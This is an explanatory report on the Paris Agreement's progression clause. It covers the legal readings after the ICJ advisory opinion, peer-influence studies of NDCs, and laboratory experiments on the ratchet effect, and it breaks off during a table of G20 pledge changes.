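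Three days later, on 16 November, the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) urged parties that had not yet submitted an NDC to do so "demonstrating progression and highest possible ambition". The matching paragraph in the Presidency's 19 November version omitted those words. Somebody may have objected to them, or the drafters may have been shortening the text, since the new paragraph also covered long-term strategies and adaptation plans. The conference adopted neither version, but the dispute that blocked the final text was not about progression.

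Governments could more directly define what a pledge must contain by agreeing on guidance about the "features" of NDCs. In Paris in 2015, they agreed to keep discussing such guidance. In 2018 they postponed the subject to 2024, and in 2024 postponed it again to 2026. In Antalya that year, several developing countries opposed even continuing the talks. The parties that do want guidance disagree about which features to include and whether it should cover only emission cuts or also adaptation and support.

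The deadlock over features began ten years before the ICJ's advisory opinion, so the Court cannot have caused it. At most, the opinion has given governments another reason to be careful. DLA Piper's *The ICJ’s advisory opinion on climate change and implications for COP30* (2025) predicted that the opinion could make consensus harder and lead some states to disclaim any intention of creating new obligations.

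### Four tests of legal character

Rajamani distinguishes the legal form of a treaty from the legal character of its provisions. In form, a treaty is either binding or not, and the Paris Agreement is binding. Character is a matter of degree, so one provision of a binding treaty can have much more legal force than another. Rajamani uses four tests to measure a provision's character.

Normative content is how clearly a provision sets a standard for what states do, and language is the choice of verb. Precision is how exactly the provision states its requirements. Oversight and review is how rigorously anyone checks. The results of these tests for Article 4.3 are as follows.

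| Test | Before the opinion | After the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Normative content | Parties expect each NDC to go further than the last and to be as ambitious as possible | NDCs must become more demanding and make an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal, under a stringent standard of due diligence |
| Language | "Will", which is weaker than "shall" | "Will", which the Court reads as prescriptive |
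| Precision | No definition of progression and no unit for measuring it | More detail on highest possible ambition, but still no definition, unit or minimum step for progression |
| Oversight and review | No Paris body may judge the content of an NDC | Unchanged |

Rajamani finds that the opinion strengthened the mitigation provisions on the first three tests but not on the fourth. For progression alone, the gain in precision looks small. Most of the new detail concerns how hard a country must try, and the opinion does not specify how much further each new pledge must go. Rajamani concludes that the Court may have widened the gap between the standard countries must meet and the Paris institutions' ability to hold them to it.

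### Where the readings differ in practice

For most pledges it makes no difference which reading is right. A government that strengthens its target even slightly satisfies both.

The two readings differ when a pledge fails to go further than the last. The Court treats this as a breach, so other states can call on the country to end it and promise not to repeat it, and can seek reparation if they prove harm. Rajamani treats it as grounds for criticism but not in itself a breach. A rich country that repeats an easy target would still be in legal trouble on her view, because she accepts that states must exercise due diligence in setting their NDCs. The readings conflict most over a country that has done its utmost and still cannot improve on its last pledge.

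The two views also require different evidence. If progression is a duty, a claimant can start by comparing the old and new pledges and leave the government to explain why the new one is no stronger. If it is only an expectation, the claimant has to prove a lack of diligence by showing what the government could have done but did not. That case is much more expensive to bring, and the cost would burden small island states and campaign groups most.

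A case between two states would give the clearest answer. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) explains that a judgment binds the states in the dispute. The judges would have to decide whether a real pledge was a progression under Article 4.3. Their judgment would not bind other countries, but those countries' lawyers could hardly ignore it. The obstacle is that a government with a weak pledge has little reason to accept the court's jurisdiction.

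The parties could settle the matter by agreeing on guidance. Bodansky explained in 2016 that conference decisions generally bind parties only where the treaty gives them that force. Article 4.13 does this for accounting rules, but Article 4.3 has no similar wording. The Court has since held that decisions can also guide how the treaty is interpreted if they express the parties' "agreement in substance". Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) cites a scholar's suggestion that over 900 past decisions might now be legally relevant in this way. A future decision could therefore confirm that progression is a duty or state that "will" expresses only an expectation. Either decision would need consensus, and the parties have failed since 2015 to agree on the features of an NDC.

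State practice can also guide the interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the words mean. A run of stronger pledges would not be enough to show this, because governments might raise their targets when solar panels become cheaper, without believing that the law requires it. The way governments explain weak pledges would be better evidence. A government that repeats its target but insists that the new pledge is a progression is behaving as though it has a duty to meet. If it instead says that it was free to repeat the target, and no other government objects on legal grounds, Rajamani's reading becomes harder to dispute.

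## The view that repeated pledging raises ambition over time

Defenders of the Paris Agreement often argue that its five-year cycle can raise ambition whether or not the progression clause is legally binding. They have to answer a standard objection from economics, the free-rider problem. A country bears the full cost of its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government would prefer that others make the cuts. Economists who start from this problem usually predict that voluntary pledges will stay too low unless someone can punish the countries that hold back.

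Defenders answer that the choice governments face changes between rounds. *Ratcheting up Paris* (Llavador, Roemer and Stoerk, 2025) describes the intended process as a virtuous cycle, in which one country's stricter target makes it easier for others to tighten theirs. There are several explanations of why that might happen, some of which do not depend on a progression clause.

### Easy entry and falling costs

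Letting governments write their own first pledge brought reluctant ones into the treaty. Falkner (2016) argues that this removed one of the biggest barriers to climate cooperation, because nobody can force a major power into drastic cuts. Governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, but nearly all of them submitted a pledge for Paris. Falkner does not think voluntary pledges are enough alone, and he stresses that the treaty combines them with public accountability and a ratchet. On this view, a modest pledge is useful mainly because the next round can build on it.

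The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale explains why the next pledge might come more easily. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) argues that the main challenge is starting climate action and spreading it, not containing free riders. Hale later named three features of climate policy that make this possible. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits, such as cleaner air. Countries also want different things, so a few will move first for their own reasons. And some technologies become cheaper as more people use them, so early movers lower the price for everyone else.

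South Africa's second pledge fits this account. In September 2021 its government lowered the top of its target range for 2030 emissions by 32% and the bottom by 12%. Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *What determines climate ambition?*, interviewed people familiar with the process, who said that big emitters had moved from obstruction to restrained cooperation as renewable energy became cheaper. The coal-dependent state power company, Eskom, was also in crisis. Cheap solar power would have reached South Africa without a progression clause, and the pledging cycle's contribution was to set a date by which the government had to review its target.

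Hale concedes that the treaty cannot force laggards to act. He expects fossil fuel industries, and the countries that depend on them, to fight harder as the energy transition threatens their survival.

### Small steps and trust

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining, made a more general argument for repeated pledging in the 1950s: people who cannot trust each other with one large exchange may still manage a series of small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and both know it, so neither wants to go first. If they split each gift into a hundred payments of $10,000 and take turns, each can stop as soon as the other does. Neither risks more than $10,000, and anyone who cheats early loses the other's later payments.

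The political scientist David Victor has applied similar reasoning to climate talks. According to Climate Central, he co-wrote a paper arguing that countries build the trust they need for deep cuts by taking small steps first.

Five-yearly pledges are much like Schelling's instalments, but the progression clause removes a safeguard. His donors can stop paying, and that threat protects each side. A government that raises its target and then sees the others fall short is still expected to raise it again, so it can only slow down, perhaps by adding one percentage point instead of ten. Schelling also wanted each side to be able to see whether the other had paid. He warned that compliance with a country's promise to increase exports "as much as possible" cannot be reliably checked, and "highest possible ambition" has the same defect.

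Trust-building and modest first pledges are also somewhat in tension. *Under what conditions will the Paris process produce a cycle of increasing ambition sufficient to reach the 2°C goal?* (Sælen 2020) models states that raise their pledges in response to what others promise and deliver. According to *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan 2025), first targets in this model drive further ambition when they are already ambitious. If so, the easy terms that bring reluctant states in may also weaken the later cycle of rising pledges. In the laboratory game reported in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues 2021), starting with easier cooperation did not build greater trust.

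### Peers, publicity and voters

Governments may also match one another for commercial reasons. If a country regulates carbon and its trading partners do not, its steel and chemical firms are at a disadvantage and can threaten to move abroad. That threat becomes much weaker if the partners adopt similar rules. Rowan expects governments to match each other most readily when they work together in many international organisations, because their officials know each other's records and meet often enough to complain.

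Publicity may also put pressure on governments, since a weakened pledge appears on a public registry. OECD's *Overview and policy highlights* describes the ratchet as "not enforced but instead induced via peer-pressure". Sachs (2020) doubts that this pressure has much effect. He argues that domestic interests will usually outweigh a government's worries about its reputation abroad, and that naming and shaming has a weak record in climate policy.

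His first objection does not rule out pressure from inside the country. Campaigners can point to the figure their own government chose in its published NDC and demand a better one at the five-year deadline. In South Africa, a commission of 22 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and science reviewed the draft of the 2021 pledge. Interviewees told Peterson and colleagues that the commission helped outweigh more sceptical government departments.

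Joining the treaty may also affect public opinion. OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* describes survey experiments in which Tingley and Tomz gave Americans scenarios where the United States either joined or stayed out of the Paris Agreement. Support for climate policies was 14 to 29 percentage points higher when the country joined, but only if the policies had moderate costs. Very ambitious pledges reduced enthusiasm. This could become a problem for a rule that requires more ambitious pledges every five years, unless technology keeps getting cheaper.

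### What predicted stronger pledges in the second round

Three statistical studies examine why only some governments strengthened their second pledges. Rowan looked for influence through trade and political networks. *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) compared seven kinds of peer group. Peterson and colleagues focused on conditions inside each country.

| Study | Sample | Measure of ambition | Method |
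|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 112 countries with quantifiable targets in both rounds | Emissions allowed by the target, as a percentage change from 2010 | Spatial regression, which relates a country's second target to its own first target and to a weighted average of its peers' first targets |
| Van Coppenolle | 138 to 142 countries, depending on the peer group | Warming in 2100 if every country were equally ambitious, under the fairness principle that suits the country best | Spatial regression, with controls for income, fossil fuel revenue, democracy and climate vulnerability |
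| Peterson and colleagues | 111 updated NDCs, with the EU counted once | Whether the new NDC lowers total emissions in 2030 (yes or no) | Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a "yes", plus case studies of Brazil and South Africa |

In Rowan's sample, 73 countries strengthened their targets, nine kept them and 30 weakened them. Rowan found that where a country's trading partners had first targets one percentage point stronger on average, its own second target was about one point stronger, after allowing for its own first target. Governments that were free riding should have set weaker targets where their peers had set strong ones, and peers' targets should have made no difference if only domestic politics mattered.

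For countries that share membership of international organisations (the political measure), the figure was 4.3 points. Peer averages vary far less between countries on this measure than on the trade measure, so the two associations are similar in size. A difference of one standard deviation in the peer average goes with a gap of roughly 18 points in the second target on the political measure and 16 points on the trade measure. When Rowan included both kinds of peer in one model, the political figure fell to 3.3, while the trade figure fell to 0.4 and no longer differed clearly from zero.

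The timing of submissions gives some further support to the idea of leaders and followers. Countries that traded heavily with the EU were especially likely to submit in the six months after it announced a new climate goal in September 2020. Rowan found no similar pattern among countries that traded heavily with the United States after President Biden presented a new target in April 2021, and suggests that other governments doubted whether American policy would last.

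Van Coppenolle also found that the first pledges of only some kinds of peers predicted a country's second pledge. One extra degree of ambition among countries in the same region was associated with about 0.27 degrees more in a country's own second pledge. The relationship was also positive for peers with similar levels of democracy and, less certainly, for those with similar voting records at the UN. Only the regional result held up consistently in her sensitivity tests. Adding regional peers raised the share of variation the model explained only slightly, from 56% to 58%.

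Among countries with similar incomes, each extra degree of peer ambition was associated with 0.55 degrees less ambition in a country's own pledge. Van Coppenolle interprets this as divergence, since a country could also have raised its ambition while its income group's average was low, though a sceptic might see free riding.

The findings of the two peer studies conflict most directly on international organisations. Rowan found that shared membership was the main channel of influence, but Van Coppenolle found no relationship for either shared organisations or negotiating blocs at climate talks. Differences in method may explain part of this, since Van Coppenolle counted only the most closely connected quarter of countries as peers and used a different measure of ambition. Rowan's effect also vanished when partners were weighted by the raw number of shared memberships instead of by their share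 of a country's total.

Peterson and colleagues estimated that the probability of a stronger pledge rose from about 34% in the least democratic countries, such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia, to 71% in highly democratic ones, such as New Zealand. It also rose from 27% in the countries that consulted civil society least to 71% in those that consulted it most. Democracies tend to consult more, and the researchers tested the two factors in separate models, so it is hard to tell which one matters. National income, fossil fuel revenue and climate finance made no clear difference. The researchers did not test for influence from other countries. Van Coppenolle also found that more democratic countries set more ambitious second pledges.

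Later pledges were also more likely to be stronger. Peterson and colleagues think earlier pledges may have inspired governments, but they also mention better scientific knowledge and growing public concern as other possible reasons. The United States also changed presidents during the same period.

### Common causes and missing comparisons

Similar targets do not prove that governments influenced each other. Neighbours may share a power market or foreign donors, and cheap solar panels may have reached them at the same time. Controlling for the first target removes differences that stayed constant, but not changes between 2015 and 2021 that affected a whole group of peers. When Rowan added controls for world region, the trade effect disappeared, while the political effect stayed the same size but became less certain.

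Rowan replies that a country's own first target is the most obvious rival explanation, and that an overlooked factor of similar strength would not erase the political effect. To erase it, an overlooked factor would have to explain 19% of the remaining variation in both the country's second target and its peers' first targets. But a factor that explained only about 2% would make the result statistically insignificant. Van Coppenolle says her study can show correlation but not causation.

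Even firm proof of peer influence would not show that the progression clause caused it. All parties entered the pledge cycle together, so there is no comparable group of countries that made pledges without the clause. Governments also matched each other before the Paris Agreement. Rowan cites a study of the 1997 Kyoto talks in which Canadian negotiators had instructions to set a target 1% above the US target. Publishing pledges at the same time might therefore produce much of the effect without a rule that each must go further than the last.

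The OECD tried to make up for the missing comparison by asking experts to imagine climate policy without the Paris Agreement. It received 70 responses from government experts in 64 countries and 178 from other specialists. Their experience makes their opinions useful, but none of them has observed climate policy without the agreement, and many work on the policies in question.

Defenders can fairly reply that the free-rider models did not predict the tightening that followed. C2ES's *The Paris Agreement A moment for reflection* (2025) concludes that the treaty "is working, but not fast enough", citing projected warming about 1°C lower than before its adoption, although cheaper technology could account for much of that change. To show what further rounds could achieve, Llavador and colleagues model 154 countries and find that unanimous agreement on a carbon budget limits warming to 1.51°C,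 with a global carbon price of $320 a tonne and yearly transfers between countries worth 0.8% of world GDP. But they assume cooperation instead of explaining how pledges would produce it, and the agreement collapses if governments depart more than slightly from that assumption.

A country can also strengthen its target without strengthening its policies. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, found that 11 of 25 countries were likely to meet their updated NDCs with the policies they already had. Almost a quarter of the countries had raised their targets without first adopting enough policies.

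Some of the improvement may also come from better forecasts. Rowan found that, among countries outside the high-income group that strengthened their targets, projected emissions growth fell from 3.5% a year in the first pledges to 1.7% in the second. Emissions across all countries outside the high-income group had grown about 2.4% a year on average from 2000 to 2015, so the first projections may have been too high.

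Rowan answers that getting governments to meet existing targets may be easier than getting them to set strong ones, because activists and national courts can hold them to targets they have already set. There is some evidence that governments take ambitious pledges seriously. In a survey of 829 climate negotiators and scientists by Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, which the OECD describes, respondents rated the most ambitious pledges as the most credible, especially in Europe. However, the main predictor of credibility was the quality of a country's institutions, so an ambitious pledge may reflect capable government more than it causes stronger policy.

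## The view that a one-way rule makes states hold back

Some economists think the progression clause works against the rising pledges its defenders hope for. A government that knows its next pledge must go further than its current one has a reason to keep the current one small. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first described it in factories.

### From factory targets to climate pledges

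*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) traces the idea to Joseph Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet factory managers. Planners used a factory's latest output to set its next target. Suppose a manager has a target of 100 tractors and could build 120. Building 120 earns a large bonus this year, but next year's target becomes 120, and the manager will miss it if a supplier fails. Building 102 earns a smaller bonus and keeps later targets easy. The planners cannot correct for this because they do not know how much the factory could produce.

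A similar effect has occurred in a market economy. Gallier and Sturm cite research by Amano and Ohashi on a Japanese rule that required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best model sold in a base year. Manufacturers held back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient sets.

A factory manager holds back to avoid harder targets. A government making a climate pledge also worries that other countries will do little while it remains tied to its own promise. Economists study that worry with public goods games.

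### A two-round example

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Every player then receives the same return from the pot, including those who put nothing in. Suppose four players receive 100 units each per round, and each unit in the pot pays 0.5 to every player. A player who gives a unit gets only 0.5 back, but the group gains because its four members together receive 2. Each player ends the round with 100 if everyone keeps everything, and with 200 if everyone gives everything.

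Suppose a player in a two-round game is willing to cooperate if the others do, but will risk losing no more than 20 units to find out whether they will. If she can give any amount in each round, she can start by giving 40 of her 100 units. If the others give nothing, she ends the round with 80 (the 60 she kept plus 20 from the pot). She then gives nothing in the second round, so her total loss is 20.

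Under a no-backsliding rule, she would have to give 40 again and lose another 20. To keep her possible total loss to 20, she can start with only 20. Under a progression rule, she must add at least one unit in the second round, so she can start with only 19. A longer game makes her more cautious, because over five rounds with no backsliding she can start with only 8 and stay within the same limit.

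The rule also reassures her somewhat, because if the others start with 40, they cannot give less later. Standard theory does not help weigh this reassurance against her fear, since it assumes selfish players, who in this game would give nothing in any round, with or without the rule. Researchers have therefore tested one-way rules on real people.

### When contributions cannot fall

Gallier and Sturm ran their experiment at the University of Magdeburg in 2019, with 340 participants in 85 groups of four. Each group played five games of five rounds. Thirty groups could give any amount in any round, and the rest played under either a no-backsliding rule or a progression rule.

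In their game, unlike the simple one above, even a selfish player would give something. A player who keeps k units earns 4.4k − 0.02k² from them, so the last unit kept is worth 4.4 − 0.04k. Each unit in the pot earns every player 1. At k = 85, the last unit kept is worth 1, the same as the giver's own return from a unit in the pot, so a selfish player keeps 85 and gives 15. At k = 10, it is worth 4, the same as the whole group's return from a unit in the pot, so the group does best when everyone gives 90. Selfish players would give the same total over five rounds under all three arrangements, but under progression they would start at 13 and climb to 17.

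Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, used the simpler game with the numbers from the example above. They recruited 368 people through a laboratory in Cologne and had them play one five-round game online in 92 groups. About half the groups played under a no-backsliding rule. The researchers also varied how often people decided. Some groups made one decision per round, while others made five, adding to their contribution in stages.

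The table puts both experiments on the same scale, where 0 is what selfish players would give and 100 is what would be best for the group.

| Experiment | Rule | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallier and Sturm | None | 49.4 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| | No backsliding | 11.3 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| | Progression | 10.1 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| Gallier and colleagues, one decision per round | None | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
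| | No backsliding | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Gallier and colleagues, five decisions per round | None | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| | No backsliding | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

In every comparison, people contributed much less at first when they could not lower their contributions later. Their contributions then rose while those of the unrestricted groups fell, and by the last round the restricted groups were giving more.

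The two experiments found different effects on total contributions. In Magdeburg, the average group gave 897 units over a game without a rule, 635 under no-backsliding and 604 under progression, or about 30% less under either rule. In Cologne, the differences in the average total were small enough to be due to chance. There is strong evidence that a one-way rule lowers the opening contribution, but mixed evidence that it lowers the total. Neither experiment found that it raises the total.

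Requiring contributions to rise, rather than merely not fall, also made little difference in Magdeburg. One likely reason is that a player could satisfy the progression rule by adding a single unit.

Gallier and Sturm think fear of exploitation explains the low start, and their data partly support this. Under the one-way rules, people who had given more than the rest of their group in one game gave less in the next than people who had not. The gap was 7.3 points under no-backsliding and 9.0 under progression, but only 0.7 without a rule, which could be chance. Many participants also saw the risk of exploitation in advance. In the first round of the first game, before anyone had lost real money, contributions were 57 without a rule and 22 or 23 with one.

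States will play only once, so the first of the five Magdeburg games may be the best guide. The loss there was smaller: the average was 47 without a rule, 33 under no-backsliding and 35 under progression. By the last round of that game, the groups under a rule had already overtaken those without one, so with more rounds they might have made up some of the difference. But if people had known the game would last longer, they might have started lower.

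### Smaller and more frequent steps

Contributions in Cologne nearly doubled when players made five decisions per round instead of one, with or without the rule. Without the rule, people gave only 17.7 units in the first decision of an average round, but they kept adding, and their contributions shrank only slowly from one decision to the next. Small steps gave players less reason to feel exploited, which fits Schelling's argument for small instalments. Players with one decision per round reacted sharply when they had given more than their group. They cut their next contribution by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2.

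The size of the steps may also explain why two older experiments seem to contradict these results. Gallier and Sturm report that Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001) both found that people gave more when they could only raise their pledges. Players in those games could revise a pledge continuously until the round ended, and started afresh in the next one. They could add a little, watch the others and stop. A government under the Paris Agreement takes one large step every five years and carries it into the next round.

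Gallier and colleagues conclude that more frequent climate commitments would help. But the players in their study could react to one another within minutes. Governments need years to replace power stations, and more time to measure what others have done, so annual pledges might give them little of the reassurance the players had.

### A binding minimum for everyone

Another remedy is to set a minimum contribution for the whole group before the ratchet starts. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the Magdeburg game. Before the first round, each of the four players proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for all. From the second round, the no-backsliding rule applied.

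If that minimum is binding, a player has no reason to propose less than 90, the best level for the group. Her proposal has an effect only when it is the lowest, and raising it then makes everyone give more. She also never has to start by giving more than she proposed.

On the same scale as before, groups with a binding minimum averaged 49.3, about twice the 24.5 of groups that had only the no-backsliding rule. They also did better than groups with no rule, which averaged about 38, but that difference is less certain. Groups with a non-binding minimum averaged about 34, which was not statistically distinguishable from the average with the no-backsliding rule alone. Only 18 groups had a non-binding minimum, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

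The non-binding groups did better in the first game, with 48.6 against 41.9 for the binding groups. Then some players gave less than the agreed minimum, and others cut back in response. By the fifth game, the non-binding groups had fallen to about 30 and the binding groups had risen to 55.

The data cover 464 participants, but 228 of them come from Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment. In the new online sessions alone, the ratchet effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence for binding minimums but only weak additional evidence for the ratchet effect.

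Alt and colleagues acknowledge that sovereign states could hardly implement a binding minimum. Inequality between countries would be another obstacle. Their four players were identical, so the same minimum suited them all. Among nearly two hundred countries, the lowest proposal might come from a very poor state or a major oil exporter and be close to zero. Separate minimums for groups of similar countries would avoid that, but governments would first have to agree on which countries belong in each group.

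### Pledges and reviews without a ratchet

If a one-way rule makes people cautious, one option is to drop it and rely on publicity. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested review on its own with 195 students in groups of five.

Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, which represented cheap and expensive ways to limit climate change. Every chip a student contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everyone lost €20. As contributions rose above 50 chips, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Since a group had only 25 cheap chips, it could not reduce the risk without using expensive ones.

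The students chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they graded one another on the German school scale before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. This peer review raised pledges somewhat, and it clearly raised targets when the grading came before or after the contributions. It affected contributions much less. Grading at the end worked best, with contributions 19% higher than without review and the average risk of catastrophe down from 84% to 62%, but even that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

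Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but so did some who pledged a great deal. Cherry and colleagues likewise found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation in their laboratory game, although they think it can act as a safeguard.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that added penalties. In Singapore, 371 participants played in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, each player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 for each unit, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The probability of disaster was (Q/100)², where Q was the group's total production. To maximise the group's average earnings, each player should produce about 19 units, which gives a 33% risk of disaster. Players who consider only their own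 average earnings would produce about 26 each, which gives a 60% risk.

After three rounds, some groups could pledge production limits for three rounds at a time, vote on them and then let each player decide whether to join. In some versions, players who joined paid 8 for every unit they produced above their pledge. In others, players rated one another, and the researchers had a tree planted in the name of the best-rated player. Most players joined and kept their pledges, but they had pledged too little, and none of these measures reduced production.

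Pledges can be too low even without a one-way rule, which matters for critics of the ratchet. For the Singapore players, making an easy pledge was also safer than breaking one. A progression rule is meant to remove that option over time, but it can work only if people do not respond by starting even lower.

### From laboratories to governments

Participants in Magdeburg earned €9.50 on average for about an hour. Governments have far more at stake and employ officials to study the consequences, so they might foresee the ratchet more clearly and hold back more. But they might also behave more like the selfish players of standard theory, who would do little with or without the rule, so there would be no cooperation for the rule to discourage.

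The experiments also had a known end after five rounds, whereas the Paris cycle has none. A promise that binds indefinitely calls for more caution. But the leader who makes it may be out of office before the next pledge is due, and a successor will have to start from the higher level.

Domestic politics can also push pledges upwards. Melnick (2025), in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, models voters who cannot tell whether their leader shares their interests or serves a special interest. Leaders who serve a special interest can make the same ambitious pledge as other leaders without penalty, then do little. Voters therefore learn nothing from pledges, and leaders who share their interests have to prove it through policy, as they would without pledges. The model has no progression rule, but it suggests that some governments will promise too much. This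 could hide a ratchet effect in the pledges without reducing emissions.

Countries are also unequal, while the players in the ratchet experiments all had the same money and costs. Where emission cuts bring the local benefits Hale describes, a country loses less if others hold back, so a one-way rule is less risky for it. Falling technology costs have the same effect, but contributions never became cheaper in these experiments.

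The most important difference is that the software in the experiments rejected any contribution that broke the rule, while a government can submit a weaker pledge, miss its target or leave the treaty. Gallier and Sturm treat this as a further reason for pessimism, since the ratchet failed even when everyone obeyed it. But a government that can escape the rule also has less reason to hold back for fear of it.

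Nobody seems to have tested directly whether governments set low first pledges because of the one-way rule. Some pledges, such as Russia's, were certainly easy to meet, but ordinary free riding or fear of missing a target would produce the same result. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) finds that states make more cautious pledges when their commitments are ambiguous, and suggests that some of these states would pledge more if their targets were clearer. This is not evidence that a one-way rule causes the caution.

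The first round is also a poor test because most governments wrote their first pledges before they had adopted the progression clause, although some could see it coming. Gallier and Sturm quote a prediction of an "upward spiral of ambition over time" from a 2014 UN negotiating document. Over a quarter of the countries in Rowan's sample weakened their targets in the second round, which suggests that many governments did not feel bound by their first pledges. If governments expected to be able to weaken their targets later, they had little reason to hold back in 2015.

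### A norm instead of a binding rule

Defenders of progression can therefore reply that a non-binding norm avoids most of the problem. In the two-round example, how much it avoids depends on p, the probability that the player will stick to her first contribution in the second round even if the others give nothing. If she starts with g, she expects to lose 0.5g in the first round and 0.5gp in the second. To keep her expected loss to 20, she can start with g = 40/(1 + p).

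With no norm (p = 0), she gives 40 in the first round and nothing in the second. With a norm that she would respect half the time (p = 0.5), she gives about 27 in the first round and about 13 on average in the second. With a fully binding rule (p = 1), she gives 20 in each round. A weaker norm leads her to start higher but is less likely to hold her to that level. Her expected total is 40 in every case. The example covers only a player who prepares for the worst, but it resembles what Gallier and colleagues observed in 2024, when the rule shifted contributions from early rounds to later ones and left the total about the same.

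A norm against backsliding would be more useful if people were already reluctant to backslide. Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues looked for this reluctance in *Ratchet up or down*, an experiment with 139 members of the United Nations Youth Associations Network from 51 countries. Each group had two members from developed countries, who received 30 tokens each, and two from developing countries, who received 10 each. Every token put into a shared pot paid 0.4 to each group member, and participants chose their contributions only once.

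In one version, the pot started empty. In the other, 40% of each person's tokens were already in it, and people could add more or take their share back out. Only 10% took any out (about 7% of the richer players and 16% of the poorer ones), although a selfish player would have taken everything. People added fewer tokens than when the pot started empty, 4.6 on average instead of 7.0, but because most left the existing tokens in, the average contribution was 13.8 instead of 7.0.

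So a starting level can discourage people from retreating even without a rule. But the researchers chose that level, and participants could not start low. Participants also made only one decision, so they never had to decide whether to follow others who withdrew. In Alt and colleagues' experiment, people who saw others fall short of a non-binding minimum responded by giving less.

The same trade-off applies to the legal dispute over Article 4.3. If governments accept the International Court of Justice's view that progression is a duty, they will find it harder to justify a weaker pledge, but they will also have more reason to pledge cautiously. If they treat progression as an expectation, as Rajamani does, they can make bolder pledges, but other parties can rely on those pledges less.

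## Whether national climate targets tightened from 2015 to 2026

Governments have now written three rounds of pledges, so researchers should be able to check whether repeated pledging raises ambition or makes states hold back. The answer depends on the measure of ambition, because a new target can be stronger than the old one in one respect and weaker in another.

### Four measures of the same pledge

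A new pledge can set a lower emissions level than the last one and still slow the pace of cuts. Suppose a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020 pledged to reach 60 million by 2030, and in the next round pledged to reach 50 million by 2035. The first pledge requires cuts averaging 4 million tonnes a year. If the country meets it, the second requires only 2 million a year after 2030. Keeping the earlier pace would require a 2035 target of 40 million.

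Two other measures need information from outside the pledge. One compares the target with a Paris-aligned path, a course of falling emissions that would meet the treaty's temperature goal. The other compares it with the emissions projected under existing policies. The table uses assumed emissions of 50 million tonnes in 2030 and 30 million in 2035 for the country's Paris-aligned path, and 70 million and 52 million in the same years under its current policies.

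| Measure | Calculation | 2030 pledge | 2035 pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Emissions in the target year | 60 | 50 | Stronger |
| Pace | Average cut per year | 4 | 2 | Weaker |
| Gap | Pledge minus Paris-aligned path | 10 | 20 | Weaker |
| Margin | Current-policy projection minus pledge | 10 | 2 | Weaker |

If current policies were set to cut emissions to 45 million tonnes by 2035, the margin would be −5 million tonnes, and the government could relax those policies and still meet its pledge.

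Article 4.3 compares each pledge with the last one, so the most natural test of progression is whether the new target sets a lower level of emissions. It is also the easiest test to pass when the target year moves later, because a country whose emissions are already falling will emit less in 2035 than in 2030 without any new effort. The test is therefore fair for most second-round pledges, which replaced one 2030 target with another, but not for most third-round pledges, which added a 2035 target to an existing one for 2030.

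The other measures also have faults. The gap changes when scientists revise the path. The margin shrinks when a government passes the laws it needs to meet its target, even though such laws are desirable.

### The first two rounds

The first pledges had no predecessors, so they can be judged only on pace, gap and margin. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that they implied growth of 0.6% a year in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, compared with about 1.1% a year since 2010. *Taking stock of national climate policies* (Roelfsema et al., 2020) estimated that the policies in force would leave emissions in 2030 between 22.4 and 28.2 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) above the best paths for limiting warming to well below 2°C and to 1.5°C. Fully delivering the pledges would close about a third of that gap.

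The second round of pledges was clearly stronger. According to the World Resources Institute's *The State of Nationally Determined Contributions* (2022), the new pledges would cut emissions in 2030 by 5.5 Gt more than the first ones. WRI (2023) compares this to eliminating nearly all the annual emissions of the United States. The pace also improved, and the IEA estimates that energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about 1% a year under the new pledges. Even so, emissions in 2030 would be only 7% below the 2019 level, far short of the 43% cut needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

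Most governments contributed to the improvement, but 30 of the 112 countries in Rowan's sample weakened their targets. The G20, a group of large economies, shows a similar pattern. *Updated nationally determined contributions collectively raise ambition levels but need strengthening further* (den Elzen, Dafnomilis and colleagues, 2022) lists the old and new targets of 17 G20 members as of January 2022, counting the EU as one member and the UK separately.

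| Result by January 2022 | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 11 | Argentina, Canada, China, EU, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, UK, United States |
| Repeated | 2 | Australia, Indonesia |
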